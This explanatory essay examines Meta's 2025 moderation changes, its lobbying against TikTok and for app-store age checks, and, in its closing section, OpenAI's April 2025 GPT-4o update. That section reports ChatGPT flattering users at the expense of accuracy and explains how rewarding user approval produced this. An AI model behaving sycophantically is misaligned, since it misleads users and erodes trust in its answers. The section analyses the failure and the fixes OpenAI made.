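Meta's automated filters had previously looked for violations of every kind, but they would now focus on illegal content and serious violations. Meta would act on less serious ones only after someone reported them. It would also require higher confidence before its filters removed a post. Zuckerberg admitted that this was a tradeoff in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent people's posts.

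The remaining changes were more openly political. Meta would start recommending political posts again and would move its US content review to Texas, where Zuckerberg thought people would worry less about biased reviewers. He also promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that, in his view, were censoring American companies.

### What competition would predict

Two of Meta's rivals had already moved toward looser moderation. While buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk promised to moderate it less. In December 2024, YouTube told its reviewers to leave up more rule-breaking videos if they judged them to be in the public interest, although this became public only in June 2025. All three companies make most of their money from advertising, so they earn more when people spend more time on their services. In *Meta's bet on decentralized moderation could be working*, the R Street Institute,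 a free-market think tank, presented Meta's adoption of Community Notes as proof that platforms respond to pressure from users.

In *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021) modelled a platform that moderates only to increase its revenue. Its users' opinions range from mild to extreme. Those with extreme opinions get the most out of posting, while everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own views. A platform that sells advertising earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible. It therefore removes extreme posts only if the mild users this attracts outnumber the extreme users it drives away.

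The platform's best policy depends on *v*, the most enjoyment a person can get from reading, and *α*, the strength of people's desire to post. If *α* is below √(2*v*), the platform should remove everything more extreme than √(2*v*). When *v* is 0.32, this limit is 0.8. If *α* is then 0.2, moderation attracts 80% of the population, compared with 57% without it. If *α* is 1, leaving everything up attracts 83%, so the platform does better without moderation. A platform that charges subscriptions moderates in fewer situations but more strictly. With the same *v*, it would remove everything more extreme than 0.46 when it moderates.

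In this model, an advertising platform might stop moderating if its users came to care more about posting. Facebook's users have done the opposite, posting less in public and spending most of their time on videos. Looser rules could still be profitable if better recommendations made the service more enjoyable, because the limit rises with *v*. But the model has only one platform, so it cannot show how a rival's rules matter. It also leaves out advertisers who do not want to appear beside offensive posts.

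*Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2023) models platforms that compete through their rules. Each user has an opinion and a range of opinions they like to read. Each platform chooses which opinions to allow, and users pick the platform that suits them better.

In one example, four groups are ordered by opinion. A large platform bans group 4 because its posts would drive away group 1. When a new platform admits group 4, group 3 moves there because it likes everything it reads there. Group 2 then follows, and the large platform keeps only group 1, which may be a tiny part of the population. The large platform could have protected itself by allowing everyone and letting group 1 leave. Dwork and colleagues call this vulnerability "insurgency bias". The example is a precise version of the argument that lenient rivals force a platform to become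 lenient.

In the opposite example, incumbency bias, a large central group will stay only on a platform where its own members write most of the posts. Smaller groups on either side want to be where the central group is, so the established platform can ban the extremes, or favour one side, and lose only the people it bans. Its rules then depend on what its owners want or what governments demand of them.

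### Where Meta's users go

Evidence from an antitrust case suggests that Facebook is closer to the second example, at least in relation to X. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. He then divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before the payments began. A ratio above 1 meant that people were choosing the app as a substitute, not just doing more of what they already did.

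When people cut their time on Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. No other app had a ratio much above 1, so X was not a close substitute for Facebook, although Meta copied this rival's system. Threads competes with X more directly, but that does not explain why Meta also changed the rules on Facebook and Instagram.

Meta's internal research also gives little reason to think that users would have left over its old rules. Public opinion of the company fell when Facebook blocked posts about protests against Covid lockdowns and when it left up Trump's posts criticising Black Lives Matter protests. But a Meta study found that people's opinion of the company had no significant and consistent effect on how often they posted, commented or liked things, or on advertising revenue. The study measured attitudes to Facebook and did not test the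 rules themselves, so a large change in what people see could still affect how much they use Facebook.

Personalised feeds may have further reduced Meta's need to moderate posts to keep its users. In Dwork and colleagues' model, a platform that could show each person only posts they liked would not need moderation to keep its users. Meta's feeds now consist largely of videos that an algorithm selects for each viewer. This makes looser rules less risky for Meta, but does not explain why it adopted them.

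### A competitor under pressure, or a dominant company?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law, sued Meta in 2020, accusing it of protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted, he decided only that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, regardless of what power it might have had when it bought the apps.

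Judge Boasberg's decision depended on competition from TikTok and YouTube. If the market includes both, Meta has about 30% of the time Americans spend on such apps. Without YouTube, Meta's share is 54% by the FTC expert's figures, which Boasberg still judged too low for a monopoly. The market he considered did not include X.

He relied partly on how use of Meta's apps changed when TikTok, a rival, became unavailable. Nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, people there were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while use was flat in a comparison group built from similar countries. Time on Instagram rose by 150%, compared with about 25% in the comparison group. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58% to 72% more than on earlier weekends, depending on the measure.

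According to a 2020 document for Meta's board, TikTok's growth was expected to cost the company $3 billion in advertising revenue. Meta responded with Reels, short videos from strangers that closely resemble TikTok's. In an experiment, users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram than users without it. Meta also lobbied against TikTok in Washington.

Meta was under strong competitive pressure, but the clearest evidence of it concerns video. The case was not about speech rules, so the U.S. District Court had no reason to look for documents on why Meta changed them. Meta could measure how many hours it was losing to TikTok's videos, and it built a product to win them back. But Zuckerberg's announcement of the new speech rules doesn't claim that strict moderation was driving users away, and it never mentions TikTok.

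The finding that Meta lacks a monopoly does not settle whether it could set its speech rules freely. The antitrust test is whether a company can profitably charge more or offer a worse service than competition would allow. Users who would leave over poor videos might stay after a change to the hate speech policy, in which case Meta could set that policy freely despite its rivals. The finding may also be overturned. The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026 and argued in May that Boasberg should have considered Meta's power at the time the FTC sued. More than two dozen state attorneys general backed the appeal, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

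### Pressure from the new administration

Trump had accused Zuckerberg of interfering in the 2020 election and threatened him with prison as recently as 2024. Zuckerberg tried to repair the relationship that year. He called Trump's reaction to an assassination attempt "badass" and phoned him to apologise for a mistaken fact-check label on a photograph, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg lifts US content guardrails in a Trump-friendly shift* (2025).

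After the election, Zuckerberg dined with Trump at Trump's Florida estate. Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund in December, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. In the days before the announcement, Zuckerberg promoted Joel Kaplan, the senior executive closest to the Republican Party, to Meta's top policy job and named Dana White, an ally of Trump's, to the board. Meta executives told Trump officials about the new speech policy in advance, according to an anonymous source in *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*.

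Meta had a lot to lose from a hostile government. The FTC case was about to go to trial, and government lawyers expected Zuckerberg to be among the first witnesses, according to OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025). Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, predicted that Meta and Amazon would try to get "some type of sweetheart deal" from her successors. Brendan Carr, Trump's choice to head the Federal Communications Commission, had also threatened the legal protections of technology companies that worked with fact-checkers, and Meta then ended its fact-checking programme.

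When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, he answered, "Probably." That is weak evidence, since Trump had no inside knowledge of the decision and gained by taking credit for it. Alexios Mantzarlis, a former director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told BNN Bloomberg that the change was "a political move, not a policy move". If Meta hoped it would end the FTC's antitrust case, it failed. The FTC went to trial under Trump and appealed when it lost, though Meta could not have known in January that this would happen.

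The companies also paid to end lawsuits that Trump had brought over the suspension of his accounts after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Meta agreed on January 29, 2025 to pay $25 million, about $22 million of it for his presidential library (OPB, *Meta agrees to pay Trump $25 million to settle lawsuit*, 2025). Trump ended his case against X in February, reportedly for about $10 million (Fox Business, *Trump scores $24.5M YouTube settlement over account suspension dispute*, 2025). YouTube settled in September for $24.5 million, of which $22 million would go to a trust overseeing the construction of a White House ballroom, according to *YouTube to pay $24.5m to settle lawsuit over Trump's account suspension* (Power, 2025).

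The companies may have made these payments to compete for government favour, each paying because its rivals did. Musk's closeness to Trump gave Meta a reason to fear that X would get better treatment. But the companies may also have responded separately to the same threat. ABC News, which is not a rival social network, had agreed in December 2024 to pay $15 million to end a defamation suit by Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay $24.5 Million to End Trump Jan. 6 Ban Lawsuit*. The ABC settlement makes a common threat more likely, though the platforms may also have been competing.

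### Zuckerberg's own reasons

Zuckerberg mainly argued that Meta removed too many harmless posts. He said that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group critical of Meta's moderation, welcomed the company's admission that automated systems had caused many errors. EFF (2025) cited reports that some of those errors had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, and hoped that Meta would apply the lighter restrictions evenly, not only to contested US political subjects.

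Mistakes can explain why Meta made its filters more cautious, but not why it rewrote the hateful-conduct policy, since removing a post that broke the old rule was not a mistake. They also don't explain the move to Texas. Zuckerberg said Meta was dropping the fact-checkers because they were instead too politically biased. Mantzarlis accused him of misrepresenting their work and ignoring research that showed its benefits.

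Zuckerberg may also have believed in looser rules all along. He had defended free expression in a 2019 speech at Georgetown University. Inserra (2025), a former Meta policy employee now at the libertarian Cato Institute, wrote in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics* that politics had played a part but that the new approach fitted those earlier views. On his reading, the election may have let Zuckerberg do what he already wanted to do. Zuckerberg called the election "a cultural tipping point" towards free speech and said users were starting to ask for political posts again. Such a change in public taste could move a company even if it had no close rival.

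### What happened afterwards

Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and on 5.1 million pieces of bullying or harassment, down from 7.9 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). These counts do not measure how much harmful content remained. Hateful-conduct removals would have fallen even with perfect enforcement, because the new rules allow posts that the old ones banned.

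Meta also said that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the first figure. If the figure is based on the number of mistakes rather than the error rate, much of the improvement could come from removing fewer posts. A company that removes 100 posts and gets 15 wrong will make only seven or eight mistakes if it halves its removals without becoming more accurate.

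A better measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram worldwide. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram by mid-2026. The December 2024 estimate implied precision of 80% to 90%, so accuracy seems to have improved modestly, if Meta calculated the figures in comparable ways. As Social Media Today pointed out, precision does not measure how many harmful posts Meta missed.

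Meta publishes estimates of the prevalence of rule-breaking posts, meaning how often they appear among the posts people see. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, and that of violent and graphic content rose more. The figures for late 2025 in the table come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
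|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the new rules) |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and work to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The latest figure is about three times the level before the change, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to the new policy. Meta changed how reviewers label samples in 2025 and planned to use AI to measure prevalence in 2026, so the early and late figures may not be comparable. The most useful evidence is Meta's acknowledgment that violent content on Facebook increased in the second quarter of 2025 because of its changes to reduce mistakes. Zuckerberg had predicted that kind of tradeoff, and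 Meta then took steps to limit the increase.

Prevalence measures only content that breaks Meta's rules, so it leaves out insults that the narrower hateful-conduct policy now permits. In April 2025, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, worried that harmful but legal posts would stay up longer where users seldom report them or report them unreliably, according to the digital rights group SMEX. The Board asked Meta to assess how the new policy affects human rights, particularly outside Western countries. Without such an assessment or independent measurements, Meta's statistics cannot show how much more abuse the targeted groups now see.

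The change did no visible damage to Meta's business. Meta (2025) reported revenue of $42.3 billion for the first quarter of 2025, 16% more than a year earlier. According to the investment site The Fifth Person, fourth-quarter revenue was $59.9 billion, up 23.8%, and more than 3.5 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day in December. These results suggest that Meta could change its rules without losing much business, as the incumbency-bias example would predict. They do not show that looser rules attracted users or advertisers, because better advertising technology contributed to the growth.

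### Competition or politics?

Meta's rivals relaxed their speech rules first, but the timing of Meta's change fits a political explanation better than a competitive one. Meta acted more than two years after Musk took over Twitter and only two months after Trump's election. YouTube relaxed its rules closer to the time of Meta's change, but it had not made this public when Meta acted, and its change also came after the election.

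In his statement, Zuckerberg mentioned X only as a model for Community Notes. He described the election as a turning point and Trump as a partner, but did not mention losing users or advertisers to more lenient services. This suggests that Meta was responding more to politics than to competition, though it is not conclusive because Zuckerberg had reasons to flatter the incoming president. Meta's advance notice to Trump's officials is stronger evidence, because the company had no need to tell them about a change aimed at competing with X.

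Companies in different competitive positions also behaved alike. Google, Meta, X and a television network all settled lawsuits with Trump. Google and Meta both relaxed enforcement of their content rules within about two months of the election. X was not a close substitute for Facebook, so pressure from a new government would explain this pattern more easily than competition for the same users.

Political pressure therefore best explains the timing and most of the changes. Real concern about mistakes probably contributed to the changes in automated filtering, and Zuckerberg's own beliefs may have made the decision easier. X influenced the form of the changes by giving Meta a replacement for fact-checkers. There is little direct evidence that Meta loosened its rules to keep users or advertisers. A future administration that wanted stricter moderation would provide a clearer test. If Meta then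 tightened its rules while X stayed lenient, competition would look even less important. If Meta kept its rules loose despite conflict with the government, either competition or Zuckerberg's beliefs would deserve more weight.

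## Meta's lobbying against TikTok and for age checks in app stores

The effect of competition is easier to see in Meta's lobbying than in its revised speech rules. In 2022 Meta paid consultants to turn Americans against TikTok, which was drawing away Meta's young users. Since 2023 it has pressed legislators to make Apple and Google check the ages of people who download apps. Both efforts look like attempts to raise rivals' costs, which can be profitable even if the company's own costs rise too.

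Suppose a new rule costs the company that lobbies for it 1 and its rival 5. The rival raises its prices or cuts its service to cover the cost, and some customers switch. If those customers bring the sponsor 2 in profit, it ends up 1 better off. The switching mostly moves profit from one company to the other, so the rule costs society 6. The sponsor gains 1 whether the rule prevents 10 worth of harm, which leaves society 4 better off, or only 3, which leaves society 3 worse off.

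A company can also gain from a law without winning any customers. If legislators are certain to impose a duty that costs 5 for whoever performs it and 1 for everyone else, each company will want the law to assign the duty to another company, which saves it 4. This is cost shifting, and a company with no competitors would want it too.

### The campaign against TikTok

In March 2022 The Washington Post revealed that Meta was paying Targeted Victory, one of the largest Republican consulting firms in the United States, to run a national campaign against TikTok. The report drew on the firm's internal emails and also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022).

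Targeted Victory worked through dozens of public relations firms and helped place opinion articles and letters in regional newspapers, especially in key congressional districts. A letter in the Denver Post, signed by a "new parent", warned about children's mental health and Chinese data collection. It praised Colorado's attorney general for joining an investigation of TikTok. Another letter went to the Des Moines Register, according to the Free Speech Project's *Facebook hires GOP consulting firm in DC area to smear rival TikTok*.

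The firm also shared a document called "Bad TikTok Clips", which linked to local news stories about dangerous teenage crazes. It worked in four states and Washington, D.C., to push stories about "devious licks", in which students vandalised their schools, and it promoted reports of a challenge to slap a teacher. Rumours of both had first spread on Facebook, and the slapping challenge never existed on TikTok.

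One director wrote that the firm needed to convey that "while Meta is the current punching bag, TikTok is the real threat". Another employee offered a "bonus point" for suggesting that Congress and state attorneys general should not focus on the bills then under discussion. The campaign therefore also served to defend Meta, which faced privacy and antitrust proposals.

Meta confirmed that it had hired the firm. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that all platforms, including TikTok, should face scrutiny that matches their growing success, Fortune (2022) reported. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, said he was proud of the work and disputed the Post's account.

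After calling Meta to ask about its reasons, the journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *The lesson Facebook won't learn* that the company had hoped to give the press a new target and to make its own content moderation look better than TikTok's. By his account, TikTok's safety staff lost weeks searching for the supposed challenges. The campaign thus raised TikTok's costs and took staff away from real dangers to children.

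The evidence of a competitive motive is much stronger here than for Meta's speech rules. The emails name TikTok, and Meta knew from its own research that teenagers spent two to three times as long on TikTok as on Instagram. But the emails came from consultants and do not show what Meta's executives approved. Some of the concerns the firm promoted, such as those about TikTok's Chinese ownership, were also reasonable.

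In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement. In January 2026 a joint venture controlled by outside investors, most of them American, took over the US business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Legislators justified the law mainly by citing the risk of Chinese control, so the 2022 campaign may have made little difference.

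A lasting ban on TikTok would probably have brought Meta a large gain, but TikTok remained a competitor under its new owners. Competition from TikTok had already helped Meta, though, by helping it win the FTC's monopoly case.

### How an app store checks ages

The Texas App Store Accountability Act divides the work among app stores, parents and the developers who make apps. The federal judge Robert Pitman set out the duties in an order reprinted in the *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026):

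1. When someone opens an account, the store verifies whether they are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. It must use a "commercially reasonable" method.
2. The store links a minor's account to a parent's or guardian's account and verifies that this adult has legal authority over the child.
3. The developer gives the app, and each purchase available inside it, an age rating and explains the rating to the store.
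4. When the child tries to download the app or buy something in it, the store shows the parent this information and asks for consent. Texas requires a separate decision each time and forbids blanket consent.
5. The store tells the developer the user's age group and whether a parent has agreed. The developer must keep out minors who lack consent.
6. If the developer changes the app significantly, the store must ask the parent again.

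A store that breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The law does not cover preinstalled apps, such as Apple's Safari browser, so a child can still reach many of the same services through their websites.

California instead requires the maker of a device's operating system to collect the user's age when they set up an account and to send the age group to apps that request it. Parents do not have to approve downloads, according to Legal 500's *The Reach Of State App Store Accountability Laws Expands In 2027* (2026).

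### The companies' lobbying

Meta first set out its position in November 2023, a few weeks after dozens of states sued it over harm to young users. Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, called for a federal law requiring app stores to get parents' approval when children under 16 download apps, according to LexisNexis. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also commissioned a poll, which found that 79% of parents wanted to approve their children's downloads and that parents preferred to do so in one place. Mark Zuckerberg made the same case to Congress in 2024.

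The company then lobbied for the Utah and Louisiana laws. By July 2025, legislators in 20 states had introduced similar proposals backed by Meta, according to *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025), a Bloomberg article republished by Insurance Journal. The article cited three people who said that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups campaigning for the bills. Neither organisation directly answered questions about the funding, though Meta said it had worked with the alliance. The alliance wrote the model text for the App Store Accountability Act, according to *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy.

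In April 2025 Meta, Spotify and the dating company Match Group launched another group, the Coalition for a Competitive Mobile Experience. It campaigns for age checks in app stores and against what its members consider unfair treatment of their products by Apple and Google. Fortune reported that it planned to help the Justice Department with its cases against the two companies. The coalition's combination of child safety with a commercial dispute makes it more likely that Meta wanted to weaken Apple and Google as well as avoid checking ages itself.

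Apple and Google answered that age checks in app stores threaten privacy and that individual apps are better placed to do them. When Meta compared an app store to a liquor store that checks customers' IDs, Apple replied that an app store is more like a shopping mall and Meta is the liquor store inside it. The App Association, an Apple-backed developer group, ran ads in four states claiming that pornography companies supported the age-check bills. The adult industry's main lobby said it was not pushing for them.

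Apple and Google have also promoted their own rules. In March 2025, Google proposed a ban on personalised advertising to minors and a dashboard where parents could manage several apps, according to LexisNexis (2025). More recently, both companies have urged legislators in Georgia, Arizona and Kansas to adopt the Mobile Ecosystem Responsibility Act. Drafts and emails obtained by Politico show that the act would bar private lawsuits and leave enforcement to state attorneys general, according to Biometric Update's *Apple, Google lobby lawmakers to remove liability from draft online safety bills*. This would protect the companies from lawsuits by parents.

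### Court rulings and the state of the laws

In March 2025, Utah passed the first law requiring app stores to check users' ages, and Texas followed in May. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, challenged both laws. Two people told Bloomberg that Meta had tried to persuade the group to stop opposing bills that Meta supported.

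Judge Pitman blocked the Texas law on December 23, 2025, days before it was due to take effect. He compared it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door and get parents' permission for children to enter. Pitman thought the law probably violated the First Amendment because it restricted almost every app without evidence that all of them were harmful. Texas had not shown, for example, that a dictionary or weather app damages teenagers' mental health. He suggested that the state could instead target apps with features shown to be addictive.

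The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). It reasoned that downloading an app is usually a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. Texas therefore probably needed to show only a reasonable fit between its rules and its aim of protecting children. The court let the state enforce the law during the appeal, and in June Apple began asking Texans to confirm their ages.

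In July, the Supreme Court let Texas's app age verification law stay in effect (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). At a hearing in August, the Fifth Circuit considered whether an app store deserves the same free-speech protection as a bookstore or is more like a shopping mall. The appeal concerns only whether Texas can enforce the law while the main case continues, which could take years, according to CCIA (2026).

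Texas was still the only state enforcing such a law in November 2026, but four others have laws due to start in 2027.

| State | Who supplies the user's age | Start of main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | App store | Mid-2026, after the appeals court's decision |
| Alabama | App store | January 1, 2027 |
| California | Operating system provider | January 1, 2027 |
| Utah | App store | May 6, 2027 |
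| Louisiana | App store | July 1, 2027 |

Utah's legislators removed the attorney general's power to enforce their law but kept the right to bring private lawsuits. CCIA then withdrew its challenge because no state enforcer was left to sue, according to the law firm Wiley's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts*. Apple and Google's alternative would prevent private lawsuits.

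Congress has not settled the question. The House passed a package of child safety rules by 267 to 117 in June 2026 but left out a provision that senators consider essential, a duty for platforms to protect children from harm, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). White House negotiators also discussed pairing age verification with limits on state AI laws, whose backers and opponents have their own lobbying campaigns.

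The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would order a study of whether devices or operating systems could perform age checks, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. The bill would not require such checks. A committee approved it in August, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote on September 30. In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass it.

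### Do positions follow from a company's place in the market?

The companies' positions match their businesses closely. According to Arizona Capitol Times' *App store age-gating bills advance* (2026), Meta, Snap and X, which run social networks, want app stores to check ages, while Apple and Google, which run the two largest app stores, do not. Google sided with Apple even though it also owns YouTube, which could benefit from age checks by Apple. This suggests that the burden on its own app store mattered more to Google than the benefit to YouTube.

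Other explanations explain less of this pattern. Pressure from parents and legislators explains why the companies had to respond, but not why they took opposite sides. According to Pluribus News, app stores became a target after technology companies successfully challenged laws that made social networks check ages. Sincere belief could explain one company's position, but it would be an odd coincidence if every company believed in the rule that suited its business.

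NetChoice, a trade group that counts Meta as a member, told Alabama legislators that courts would block the app-store bill Meta was supporting, according to Biometric Update's *Regulations, but not for us*. NetChoice and CCIA, another of Meta's trade groups, also sued to stop Florida from barring children under 14 from social networks. But these groups represent many companies, so their lawsuits are only weak evidence of Meta's own views.

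Those lawsuits are protecting social networks less reliably. In October 2026 an appeals court allowed Florida to enforce its law, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*. The Fifth Circuit later lifted a block on Mississippi's age checks for social networks. If Meta must know its users' ages anyway, it has more reason to want Apple and Google to verify them.

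Rivalry explains less than this division suggests. Meta benefits if Apple does age checks that Meta would otherwise have to do, even if Meta takes no business from Apple. A social network without competitors would have the same incentive. The coalition's complaints about app stores show that rivalry contributed, but the incentive to shift this work to Apple accounts for most of the pattern. The campaign against TikTok is the clearer example of a company using politics to hurt a direct competitor.

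### Which rule would be better?

The best argument for Meta's position is that one age check is better than many. A parent whose child uses 20 apps could prove their relationship to the child once and approve downloads in one place. Only the store would need to see the child's identification, and each app would receive the child's age group. Theresa Garcia Robertson, a Meta lobbyist, told Alabama senators that asking parents to share personal information with every app would be a "privacy nightmare". A shared check would also cover small apps whose developers could not build a reliable system.

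Parents seem to like the idea of age checks in app stores. In a poll described in the opinion article *Stronger parental controls can bridge the gap in app safety*, 85% supported age verification and parental approval there. ALLvanza, an advocacy group, commissioned that poll, and Meta commissioned the earlier one. Neither poll shows whether parents would still want the system after repeated requests for consent.

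The best argument against Meta's position is that app stores do not control what happens inside an app. A parent can approve Instagram without knowing which videos it will recommend or who will contact their child. Only Meta can change those features, so putting the main burden on app stores could weaken Meta's incentive to reduce harm to children.

Adults who only want a harmless app may also have to provide a driving licence or a face scan, according to Mediaite's *GOP-Led App Store Bill Ramps Up Amid Dire Privacy Concerns*. This data could leak. Children could avoid the checks by using a web browser. Small developers may struggle with different rules in each state, though this objection comes from the Apple-backed App Association.

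The merits of these arguments don't depend on which company makes them. A legislator who rejected every proposal that helped the company backing it would have to reject Apple's and Google's bills as well as Meta's. Rivalry can also help legislators, because each side has a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's plan. Joel Thayer, a supporter of app-store checks, argued in the Bloomberg article that child safety bills fail when large technology companies unite against them and advance when the companies split.

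The two approaches are also compatible. A company whose app receives a reliable age signal can no longer easily claim that it did not know a user was a child, and this may trigger duties under privacy laws, as Legal 500 pointed out. App-store checks could therefore increase Meta's legal obligations while saving it the cost of verification. Meta's settlement with the states, which still needs court approval, would require age assurance on its own services. A sensible law could require app stores to supply users' ages and apps to protect children, but neither side's lobbying has focused on both.

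## How OpenAI tuned ChatGPT for use and growth in 2025

Competition can change a company's products as well as its politics. The best-documented example in AI is ChatGPT's flattery of its users, which became so heavy after an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Flattery can bring people back more often, and OpenAI was competing with Google for users. But a developer can also make a chatbot flattering by mistake, or in pursuit of growth it would want even without rivals.

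### How user approval shapes a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to predict text. Its developer trains it on good example answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The developer decides how much each signal counts.

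Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. Once approval makes up more than a third, the flattering answer scores higher, and at half it leads 7.5 to 6.5. A developer may add users' ratings to the reward because a thumbs-down usually marks a real error, without noticing that the reward now favors flattery.

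User approval matters again when the company chooses between finished versions. In an A/B test, the company gives different versions to different users and compares their ratings and how often they return. This is a poor check on flattery because it measures much the same thing as the training signal, so a model that has learned to win approval will also do well on the test. To catch flattery, a developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on what users like, such as whether the model abandons a correct answer when someone objects.

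People sometimes prefer flattery to accuracy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Anthropic found in 2023 that models of human preferences often favour convincingly written sycophantic answers. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to use such preferences. According to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024.

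People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions with heavy training of this kind were hardly better at science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, in what one of them called a "wow" bump. LM Arena publicly ranks competing companies' models, so it directly rewards companies for making answers likeable.

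### The April 2025 update

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not isolate each change's effect, but thought users' ratings had probably made the problem worse.

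OpenAI put the update through four kinds of checks before release.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked the update |
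| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff's judgement of the model's behaviour | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, and reported details that OpenAI had left out. Staff called the version that won the A/B test HH. Four employees said that users in the test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too prone to prolong conversations and praise the user, and opened a discussion channel about its sycophancy.

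The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the discussion channel was about sycophancy. In both accounts, experienced staff warned managers, who released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call".

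The company completed the release on Friday, April 25, and users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

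In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also changed its release procedure so that problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability could block a launch even when A/B results were good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned early trials with volunteers, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing.

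But the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, though less obviously. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the restored March version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

### Harm to users and later corrections

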